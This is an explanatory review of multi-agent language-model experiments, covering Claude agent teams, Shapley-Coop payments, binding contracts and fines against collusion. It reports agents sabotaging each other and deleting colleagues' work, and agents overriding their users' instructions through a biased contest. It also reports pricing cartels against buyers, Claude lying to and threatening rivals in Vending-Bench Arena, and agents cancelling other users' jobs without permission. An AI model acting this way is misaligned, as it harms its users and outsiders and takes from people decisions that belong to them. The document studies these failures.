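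Wrong beliefs about a partner can also last. Choi and colleagues had an agent pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners for 50 rounds. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, which the agent could discover only by trying both. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a smaller Qwen model usually settled on one partner within a few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. An agent that stays with the worse partner gets about five fewer correct answers over the 50 rounds, and it never discovers its mistake because it gets no further evidence about the partner it dropped. A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to less-tested partners mostly found the better one. In a larger test, prompting agents to balance trying new partners with using proven ones often worked worse than choosing partners at random.

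All these predictions also depend on the agents sharing a goal. In the games by Mu, Li, Riedl and Hayler and their colleagues, every agent gained when the team did, so none had a reason to mislead another. If the partner in the two-room example earned a private bonus whenever both agents searched B, it could step left 90% of the time even when bound for B, so that the other agent would expect it in A and go to B. An agent that knew about this habit would still put the probability of A at 50% after seeing a left step. An agent that believed the old figures would calculate 82% and search B, and the team would earn nothing whenever the partner was also bound for B.

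## Claude agent teams with common and contradictory goals

In August 2026, Anthropic reported experiments with teams of its Claude models on larger tasks than the games in the last section. Some teams had a common goal, such as finding security flaws in software, and others had contradictory orders. Many of the results appear only as rates in charts. The independent commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that Anthropic released the results without a formal paper or code, so outsiders cannot check the details.

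### Searching for software flaws

In the first experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The agents could post on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating. The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview.

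| | Team with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core code only | About 4.9 | 3.2 |

The team found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but it also had a larger area to search. The independent agents had to concentrate on the core directories of each project, while the team could look wherever it expected flaws to be easiest to find. About half of its findings came from outside the core. Without these, it found about five flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' three. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since the independent agents found only 21 flaws. The true gap could also be larger, because the calculation still counts the tokens the team used outside the core.

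The yields are similar because this kind of search is easy to divide. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that when a flaw lies in one piece of code, independent agents that each scan a part can find it. The compiler team could divide its failing tests in the same way until it reached the Linux kernel.

The team therefore seems to have gained mostly from choosing where to look. The forum may have helped with this choice, but the experiment had no independent agents that were free to search anywhere, so the forum's effect can't be separated from the effect of that freedom. The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such teams will eventually outperform uncoordinated searches.

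Both methods found the same 12 flaws, but the team missed the other nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, although it used four times as many tokens. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible should probably use both methods.

### Up to 80 agents building one game

A game is harder to divide because its parts have to work together. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and each team had a forum and a shared code repository. The researchers tested five Claude models with three prompts:

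- The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work with each other.
- The second prompt prescribed which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- The third prompt made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at a speed that didn't suit human players, had incomprehensible interfaces, and were very hard to learn.

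This result is weak evidence against roles. The games were poor under all three prompts, and a chief executive might have improved the division of work without making the game playable. Anthropic attributes the poor games to the models' lack of taste and need for human direction, which neither a role nor a better chain of command would fix. The published charts also average the results for the three prompts, so they don't show whether any prompt helped the agents combine their work.

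The charts show how the models differed. The first measure was the share of pull requests (proposals to change the project's main version) that the team had merged, or accepted, by the end. The second was code sharing, or how far an agent worked in files that others had also written. For each file, the researchers took the proportion written by other agents, then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more code.

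Suppose an agent writes 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another. Other agents wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so its score is

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18

An agent that works only in its own files scores 0. One that makes small contributions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

| Model | Merging | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Low, and much lower in large teams | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
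| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | High | Very low, because most agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively high |

In teams of 80, the agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both completed few. Many of the requests conflicted with other changes, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but Anthropic says they did so "only by hardly working together at all".

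Carlini used lock files and Cursor used planners to keep agents apart, which let many agents work at once in both projects. This separation is riskier when parts depend on each other in ways that nobody has specified. If one agent writes the combat in a fantasy game and another writes the inventory, each part can work alone and still fail when the player picks up a sword. Sonnet 5 came closest to real joint work, but its games were no better. High rates of merging and sharing show that agents can combine their changes, but they are a poor measure of whether the result is worth having.

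### When identical agents make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, all the agents started at the same time, and 18 out of 30 created a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

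Duplicate names are easy to change, but shared mistakes are more serious because they can make all the agents fail at once, even when the average failure rate stays the same. If 30 independent agents each make a certain mistake 10% of the time, usually about three will make it and the other 27 can carry on. If all 30 always make the same decision, there is a 10% chance that they all make the mistake and a 90% chance that none do. For the same reason, Anderson recommends always using a different model to monitor an agent, ideally one from a different family.

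In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Constant requests can help an agent get ahead if the others wait their turn, but they block the system when every agent sends them. Identical agents responding to each other in identical ways caused the same difficulty in the cooperative games.

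Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on common practices could help, depending on their prompts and how inclined the model is to collaborate. But talking was not enough in two of its experiments. Agents that built ray tracers and compilers could communicate, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Agents also communicated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. They settled on one strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

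A limit on requests would deal with the overloaded queue more directly. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* proposes that the system enforce such limits, along with waiting times between attempts, instead of relying on the agents to restrain themselves. Agents in ordinary use will probably vary more than these did, since they will have different instructions and histories and run on different companies' models. The experiments show what can happen when many copies face the same situation. The figure of 2.4 million comes from a single run.

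### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents with the same goal can also make a bad decision when they have different information. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile" task, a design from social psychology. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, and only one agent knows each of the facts that should decide the vote.

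Suppose the group has to choose between two flats. All four agents know that the first is cheaper, larger and closer to the station, but one also knows that the city plans to demolish its building. The group will choose correctly only if that agent realises the fact matters and mentions it, and the others then give it more weight than the three advantages they all know about.

| | Right option won a majority |
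|---|---|
| Mythos 5, groups of four | About 85% |
| Other Claude models, groups of four | 17% to 36% |
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |

Each model played 400 rounds. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the right option a majority 31% of the time (5/16), because a two-two split is not a majority. Most models therefore did no better than coin tosses on decisions that were easy for one agent with all the facts. Stronger models did better, but even the best left a gap of about 15 percentage points.

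Anthropic notes that human groups fail either because nobody mentions the unshared fact or because nobody presses it once a consensus has formed. It does not report how often each failure happened among the agents. Other experiments suggest that the second failure is common. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams had more trouble using the expert's knowledge than identifying the expert. They tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and larger teams did so more.

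Paliskara and colleagues found something similar in a simulated clinic, a task with more steps. The clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. Each caller had a separate agent, and in half the scenarios the facts that made a case urgent were spread over two to five calls. Opus 5 teams handled 70.2% of these cases successfully, while a single agent that took every call handled 84.6%. Missing information explains only part of the gap. In 80% of the cases the team missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent that acted on the case had them when it last acted. These agents usually offered the urgent patient a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

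More explicit instructions solved most of this problem. The researchers told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information that arrived through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across all scenarios, the success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But the single agent did not get the extra instructions, so the comparison does not show that a team is better than one agent with the same instructions.

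Anthropic also tested how agents deal with a source that lies. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener had no warning that any of them might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

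Making agents more suspicious of everyone would reduce their reliance on the lying scout, but it would also make them quicker to dismiss the one agent that knows about the demolition. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found a related trade-off, in which the teams' habit of seeking consensus wasted expertise but made them more resistant to hostile members. Human institutions treat different sources differently. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and notes that agents have nothing equivalent.

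### One program, three languages

In all these team tasks, the agents could agree on what counted as success. For its last experiment, Anthropic gave three agents orders that they could not all carry out. Each had to rewrite the server side of the same application in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The three agents used the same model, worked on separate machines and had access to a fourth, where the program ran. At first they did not know about each other. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

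All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. The evidence did not justify this conclusion, because either a hostile rival or a colleague with different orders could have undone an agent's changes. To find out which, the agent would have to look for other evidence, for instance by asking.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

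| Outcome | Meaning | Likely result for the three users |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent shuts the others out | One gets the program they ordered |
| Passivity | All but one agent stop taking part | One gets the program they ordered |
| Truce | All agents agree on a way to end the conflict | Depends on what they agree |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on when time runs out | Probably nobody gets a stable program |

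With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually reached some outcome within two hours.

The 98% figure describes how episodes ended, and the agents often behaved worse before that. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, and observes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force more quickly. Some damage also can't be reversed, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a colleague's work.

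In many of the successful episodes, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in writing, removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are thinking and how they will react. The cooperative games tested this same ability, theory of mind, but here it helped the agents discover that they did not share a goal.

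The researchers made the test deliberately harsh by creating the contradiction and giving the agents wide powers over the shared machine. Anthropic says behaviour seen in real use inspired the design, but it describes no actual case. The experiment can therefore show how such a conflict develops, but not how often one occurs. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*, thinks two agents could cause an incident in practice "simply because neither understands the intent or authority of the other". He recommends giving agents only the permissions their task requires and having humans approve sensitive actions.

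### A contest that two users lost

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by agreeing to write the program in each language and keep the version that performed best. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust version won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up control of the code and abandoned their users' instructions.

The contest was less neutral than it looked. The Rust agent proposed an objective test, but in its private reasoning it predicted that Rust would probably win and described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to seem to be choosing measures that favoured its side. Rust programs often run fast, so the result may have been technically correct. But the Go user might have chosen Go because the people who maintain the program know it, and a speed test would not measure that.

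The agents behaved clearly better in the contest than when they sabotaged each other, but the contest fulfilled their orders no better than force did, since only one of the three users got the right language. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* describes this as a successful truce but a failed delegation. The agents had decided what should happen when their users' instructions conflict, a decision that belonged to the users. In the truces where the agents stopped and asked for a human, they left that decision to people.

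Anthropic does not report how many of the truces were contests and how many ended in a request for help, so the 98% may not be the share of episodes in which Mythos 5 served its users well. It could include many runs in which two users would have learned only afterwards that their instructions no longer applied.

The three orders were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed. That is a good reason to choose one language, but a much weaker reason for the agents to make the choice themselves through a contest. They could have sent a short message asking the users whether they worked for the same company, whether one of them had authority over the program, or whether each could have a separate copy.

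### Cooperation at the customer's expense

In the contest, the agents cooperated against the interests of the people who had instructed them, but they can also cooperate against the interests of people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. If buyers go to the cheapest seller, each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost.

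When the agents had a private channel, they quickly began to collude. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. The agreement benefited each agent's owner at the buyers' expense.

Anthropic says the agents still colluded without a direct channel, by matching prices to the penny on a public listings board. Equal prices don't prove collusion, because perfect competition would also lead identical sellers to the same price. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far the price was above the wholesale cost, which the report does not give.

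Training can affect such behaviour. Anderson cites a simulated business competition, Vending-Bench Arena, in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it omitted that training for Opus 4.8. Anderson concludes that developers face a difficult balance, because agents that defer readily to a group are easier to draw into collusion, but agents that hold firmly to their own task may escalate a conflict they should have dropped.

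### Users whose requests only partly conflict

Directly contradictory orders are probably rare. More often, people's goals compete for the same money or time but leave room for compromise. Paliskara and colleagues studied this situation with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared the results of a team in which each user had a separate agent with those of one agent serving everyone. Besides the clinic, they tested a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, and group orders and bookings.

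In the shared-budget test, 4 to 16 researchers each had a list of jobs for an agent to run overnight, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the highest possible value. A team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other scored 30%, while one Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers scored 64%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Without messages, the Opus 5 team scored 7% and the Sonnet 5 team 2%.

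Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As the team grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models were too forceful, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did.

Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference may not have caused the higher scores, but it plausibly could have, since stopping a minor job frees money for an important one. The team's total score can therefore rise even when one person's agent cancels another person's work. Neither a group score nor a rate of truces shows how individual users fared.

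*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the chief executive in the game-building test lacked authority because it was only a persona in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control a budget. The results from Paliskara and colleagues only partly support this explanation. They added a lead agent to the Claude teams that shared a budget. In some versions, only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the results at every team size. When instructed to rank jobs by value, teams with either kind of lead also beat the single agent in the scenarios with four and eight users.

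Authority made little difference in the group orders. Each scenario included one user with a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the researchers reran orders that had ignored it. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47.4% of the Opus 5 reruns respected the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns with no change. Agents missed requests because they ordered too early. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. With the rule mentioned earlier, that agents must read their messages before ordering, 73.1% of the Opus 5 reruns respected the request.

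A lead agent helped where nobody was setting priorities, and a rule about reading messages helped where agents acted too soon. The rule can work only if the agent is still able to meet its user's request after reading the messages. In the programming test, the Go agent could not have delivered a Go program without overriding two other users, even if it had read every message from its rivals.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends settling such cases with rules that the agents cannot renegotiate. The rules would define when work must stop and return to a human, which parts of the system each agent may change, and who independently decides whether a task is complete. Nobody has yet tested these rules on the three-language problem, and someone would still have to decide which user has priority. Payments between agents, which the next section covers, could compensate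 the two agents that gave way, but the users who asked for Go and TypeScript would still not have their programs.

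## Shapley-Coop: payments between self-interested agents

A self-interested agent may refuse a job that would help the whole team, because it would do the work while another agent got the benefit. If the second agent pays the first, the job can be worthwhile for both. Hua and colleagues built Shapley-Coop on this idea in 2025. Its agents negotiate over who does what, offer each other payments for help, and divide the reward afterwards according to what each contributed. The system is modeled on human employment and subcontracting, where people with different aims work together because one pays the other.

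### Measuring a contribution

An agent's contribution is hard to measure when the agents depend on each other. Suppose a bus report is worth 6 points. One agent has the fare data, and either of two others could write the text. The team would lose all 6 points without the data agent but none without one of the writers, because the other could write the text. By this measure, neither writer deserves any points, even though the team needs at least one of them.

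The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, solves this by crediting each agent with what it adds when the agents join the team one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Three agents can join in six orders. The data agent adds 6 points in the four orders where a writer is already there and nothing in the two where it comes first, so its share is 4. Each writer adds 6 points only in the order where the data agent comes first and that writer comes second, so its share is 1.

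The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

Here φᵢ is agent i's share, n is the number of agents, and v(C) is what a group C could earn without the others. The sum covers every group that agent i could join, including the empty one. The last bracket is what agent i adds to the group, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of C arrive before agent i.

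According to *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the Shapley value is the only division in which the shares add up to the whole reward, interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's share of two jobs together is the sum of its shares of each.

### The escape room

Hua and colleagues illustrate the method with two agents in a locked room. One loses 1 point by pulling a lever that lets the other leave through a door and earn 10, so together they gain 9. Neither can escape alone, so in each order of arrival the first agent adds nothing and the second adds 9. Each agent therefore adds 4.5 on average, and that is its share. To reach this split, the agent that escapes pays 5.5 to the one that pulled the lever. The first then has 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, and the second has −1 + 5.5 = 4.5.

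Without payments, the paper describes a dilemma in which neither agent pulls the lever and the total is 0. The payoff table printed in the paper differs from this description. It gives an agent the following points:

| | Partner at the door | Partner at the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at the door | −1 | 10 |
| Agent at the lever | −1 | −1 |

In the payoffs as printed, two agents waiting at the door lose 1 point each, for a total of −2. An agent whose partner is at the door gets −1 whether or not it pulls the lever, so any payment is enough to make helping worthwhile. If agents lost no points by waiting, as the text implies, pulling the lever would leave the agent 1 point worse off, and the door would be the better choice whatever the partner did. The agents would then face a real dilemma, and an agent would need a payment of more than 1 point to help.

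The exact payment matters more for fairness than for cooperation. If waiting carries no penalty, both agents gain from any payment between 1 and 10 points, and 5.5 is the midpoint of that range.

Even with a payment, the agents still have to agree on who pulls the lever. Once they agree to split the gain equally, each gets 4.5 if they go to different places and loses 1 if they go to the same place, no matter who pulls the lever. They then have the same problem as the two identical agents choosing between rooms A and B, and would fail half the time if each chose at random.

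### How the agents bargain

The agents settle such questions with three kinds of message in a fixed format. An agent can state what it plans to do, propose a payment and give a reason, or respond to a proposal by accepting it, rejecting it or making a counter-offer.

Before acting, each agent roughly estimates how much the whole team could earn. It then judges whether its planned action would help or harm the others, without putting a number on the effect. Finally, it asks for payment if the action would help them, or offers compensation if it would harm them. In the escape room, the agent planning to pull the lever would ask for a share of the 10 points.

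The agents calculate payment amounts only after the task. Each agent adds up what the team earned, estimates how much less the team would have earned without its contribution, uses this estimate to calculate a Shapley value, and negotiates the final division.

The formula that the paper gives for this last calculation has an error. A Shapley value averages what an agent adds to each possible group, but this formula uses the agent's contribution to the full team for every group. The fractions in the formula add up to 1, so averaging the same number over all groups just gives that number back:

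φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here N is the full team. In the escape room, the team earns 9 points with both agents and nothing if either is missing, so each agent would claim all 9. In the bus-report example, the data agent would claim all 6 points and each writer would claim none. The faulty formula gives too much to irreplaceable agents and too little to replaceable ones.

This may be a slip in the notation, because the paper defines the Shapley value correctly elsewhere, and Hua and colleagues describe an average over all groups in their conference slides. But the written procedure has the same gap, since each agent estimates only its contribution to the full team. A correct calculation needs a value for every group. Four agents can form 16 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 agents can form more than a million. A finished task shows only what the full team earned, so someone has to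 estimate the other groups' values or rerun the task without some agents. The paper has agents call a function for the calculation but does not explain how the function gets these values.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* handles large teams by sampling random orders in which agents join. It also subtracts what each agent costs to run, so an agent that does good but expensive work gets less credit. Shapley-Coop instead relies on bargaining to correct the formula's errors. Two agents that each claim 9 out of 9 can still agree on 4.5 each, but they reach that split through negotiation rather than calculation.

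### Three tests

Hua and colleagues first tested the escape room with DeepSeek-V3. Agents that could not negotiate consistently failed. Agents that could talk but had no method for setting prices occasionally cooperated. Those that reasoned about helping and harming before they acted cooperated, but often divided the gain unfairly because the first agent to reach an agreement could get more than its share. With the full method, the agents cooperated and divided the gain nearly equally.

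The second test was a game in which four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. Each turn, a hero can throw a fireball at the boss, heal the most injured hero, or taunt the boss so that it attacks the taunter. Throwing a fireball earns the hero 2 points, while healing or taunting earns half a point. The team also earns a shared reward for winning quickly with few deaths. If all the heroes attack, each earns the most points per turn, but the boss kills the weakest ones. The table shows the heroes' total damage in three runs at each difficulty level.

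| Damage needed to win | Negotiation without pricing | Shapley-Coop |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,602, 1,282, 1,224 | 2,054, 2,104, 2,052 |
| 2,500 | 1,256, 1,311, 2,194 | 2,525, 2,530, 2,603 |
| 3,000 | 1,723, 2,224, 1,507 | 3,158, 2,924, 3,097 |

By these figures, the teams using Shapley-Coop won eight of nine games and the others won none. The Shapley-Coop teams taunted the boss 62 times in total, compared with 12 for the other teams, and all four of their heroes shared this low-reward task.

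The difference is large, but payments may not explain all of it. The example prompt tells the agents to ensure "overall team success" as well as their own benefit, so they partly share a goal. In the negotiation printed in the paper, the agents agree on who should taunt without mentioning a price. Testing a team with the same instruction but no payments would have shown how much the payments added.

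Hua and colleagues also used the game to test whether the agents divided the reward fairly, by comparing each hero's share with an "expected" share. With the full method, the agents' shares differed from the expected shares by an average of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when the agents reasoned only before the action. But the expected shares were all between 22% and 30%, so giving each hero a quarter would have produced an average difference of only 2.0 points.

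The expected shares also match the sum of each hero's damage, healing and blocked damage, divided by the team's total, which is not what the arrival-order method would normally produce. In one run at the hardest level, the first hero dealt 996 points of damage and blocked 600. That makes 1,596 of the team's 5,904 points, or 27.03%, exactly the expected share in the paper. This calculation would give the Shapley value only if each hero's work were worth the same no matter who else was on the team. Here it isn't, because a hero who keeps a teammate alive also makes that teammate's later fireballs possible.

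In the third test, agents in the simulated software company ChatDev wrote two programs and then negotiated how to share the credit. The researchers compared the result with a project-management measure that gives a range for each role's share, based on its lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the 12 shares fell within their ranges. For a body mass index calculator, the chief technology officer got 25% for two decisions, above its maximum of 11.7%. The programmer, which wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code, also got 25%, below its minimum of 30.9%.

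Negotiating this way could reward the agent that argues best. In the negotiation over the second program, a painting application, the programmer insisted, "Without me, no app exists," and got 35%. The chief product officer called the chief executive's request for 20% excessive, then got 20% for itself, above the top of its own range. Because the test measured only how the agents divided the credit and had no comparison team, it could not show whether the prospect of payment produced a better program.

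### Does payment preserve autonomy?

Hua and colleagues say Shapley-Coop preserves the agents' autonomy. In the boss game, the agents did decide who would taunt and how to divide the reward, and each could reject an offer. In ChatDev, the roles determined who wrote the code, and the agents decided only how to divide the credit. The designers decided the message format, when bargaining took place and what principle the shares should follow.

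None of the three tests included a team that followed a fixed rule for the same choices. In the boss game, a rule that the healthiest hero should taunt might have worked just as well. The experiments therefore do not show that payments work better or leave agents more freedom than the rules and roles that Hua and colleagues criticise.

The method also depends on agents keeping their promises. In the escape room, the agent at the lever has already taken its loss when the other leaves with 10 points. A purely selfish agent would keep all 10, and a partner that expected this would not pull the lever. The paper does not explain what happens if an agent refuses to pay. It also acknowledges that agents cannot adjust prices during the work.

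### Contracts that a program enforces

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested payments that became binding once the agents accepted them. In each of the four games used, an agent gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and prompted each agent to maximise its own points.

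In one of the games, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent therefore earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the agents sign a contract that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points, each earns 1 point more by cooperating instead. With a cooperating partner, an agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 3 − 2 = 1 if it defects. With a defecting partner, it gets 0 + 2 = 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, because the two payments cancel out.

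Each agent wrote and proposed such a contract, the group voted, and every agent then decided whether to accept the winner. Tewolde and colleagues compared this with three other arrangements. In the first, agents could hand their decision to a mediator that followed a published plan, which the agents had also proposed and chosen by vote. In the second, the same partners played repeatedly. In the third, agents changed partners but could look up how a new partner had behaved before. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates.

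| Arrangement | Average result | Result after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Record of past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column simulates users switching over time to whichever models earn the most. Without any arrangement, this pressure removed the little cooperation there was. With contracts, it pushed out models that handled them badly, and cooperation became almost complete.

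The contracts did not always divide the gains fairly. When answering without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14 on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored 0.56 and was sometimes "overly nice", according to Tewolde and colleagues. The contracts could also fail because agents remain free to reject them. If every agent expects the others to reject the contract and defect, none can do better by acting differently on its own.

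This is stronger evidence for payments than the Shapley-Coop tests, since it compares several arrangements across models and games. But the environment made the payments automatically, which solved the problem of the escaping agent keeping its 10 points.

### Fines in a simulated market

A penalty works much like a payment, but it can apply to agents that never agreed to a deal. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested penalties on agents that could gain from colluding. Two agents ran competing firms in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm could make two products. The agents could not exchange messages, but they saw past prices, profits and market shares.

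The firms can collude by dividing the market. If each makes mostly one product, it has a near-monopoly and can charge more. The researchers scored the collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The score combines how far each firm specialised in one product with how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what ordinary competition between the two would produce.

They compared three conditions:

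- With no governance, the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt banned collusion and dividing the market, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms.
- With enforced sanctions, a program watched the market and could issue a warning, then fines, then a suspension. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing.

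Each condition had 90 runs, divided among three models and three pairings of different models. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The prohibition changed the score little on average, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score for all six combinations of models. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction.

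Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which a penalty should deter a selfish agent:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the program catches the agent, S is what the agent loses if caught, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. If collusion brings in an extra $500 and the program catches the agent half the time, the penalty has to be at least $1,000. This can deter agents that don't think collusion is wrong, as long as they weigh the expected penalty against the extra profit.

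The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the messages about them. The sanctioned agents received a notice in every round with their status and advice to "Diversify across commodities". The agents under the written prohibition received the same general text each time. A condition with the notices but no fines would have shown whether the money mattered. The researchers also tuned the sanctions in earlier trials but mention no similar tuning of the prohibition.

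Another weakness is that the program fined firms for specialisation and market dominance, which the collusion score also measures. Two firms that both made a little of each product could keep prices high and still get a good score. Profits fell by 16% compared with no governance, but the fines may account for some or all of that. The result is good evidence that sanctions stopped the firms from dividing the market, but weaker evidence that customers paid less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

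### When agents have to punish each other

In the Cournot market, a program enforced the rules at no cost to firms that followed them. In a team without such a program, the agents have to enforce the rules themselves, and each would prefer that another agent do it.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a game in which, each round, they could join a group with sanctions or one without. Each agent received 20 tokens per round to keep or put into its group's common fund. The game multiplied each fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents were in the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in, so keeping a token was better for that agent but worse for the group. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to take three from another member or give another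 member one.

The results depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 of people in an earlier study. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, contributed 5.4. The people punished others 1.66 times for every reward they gave. GPT-4o rewarded others but almost never punished them, and still contributed 13.7 tokens. Groups of generous agents can therefore do well without punishment, but these results don't show how they would deal with a selfish member.

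The threat of punishment may not work on language models as it does on people. In a similar game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, while the agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Agents that contributed more were also punished more, which defeats the purpose of punishment. The firms in the Cournot market did respond to sanctions, perhaps because each notice stated the reason, the size of the fine and how to avoid another.

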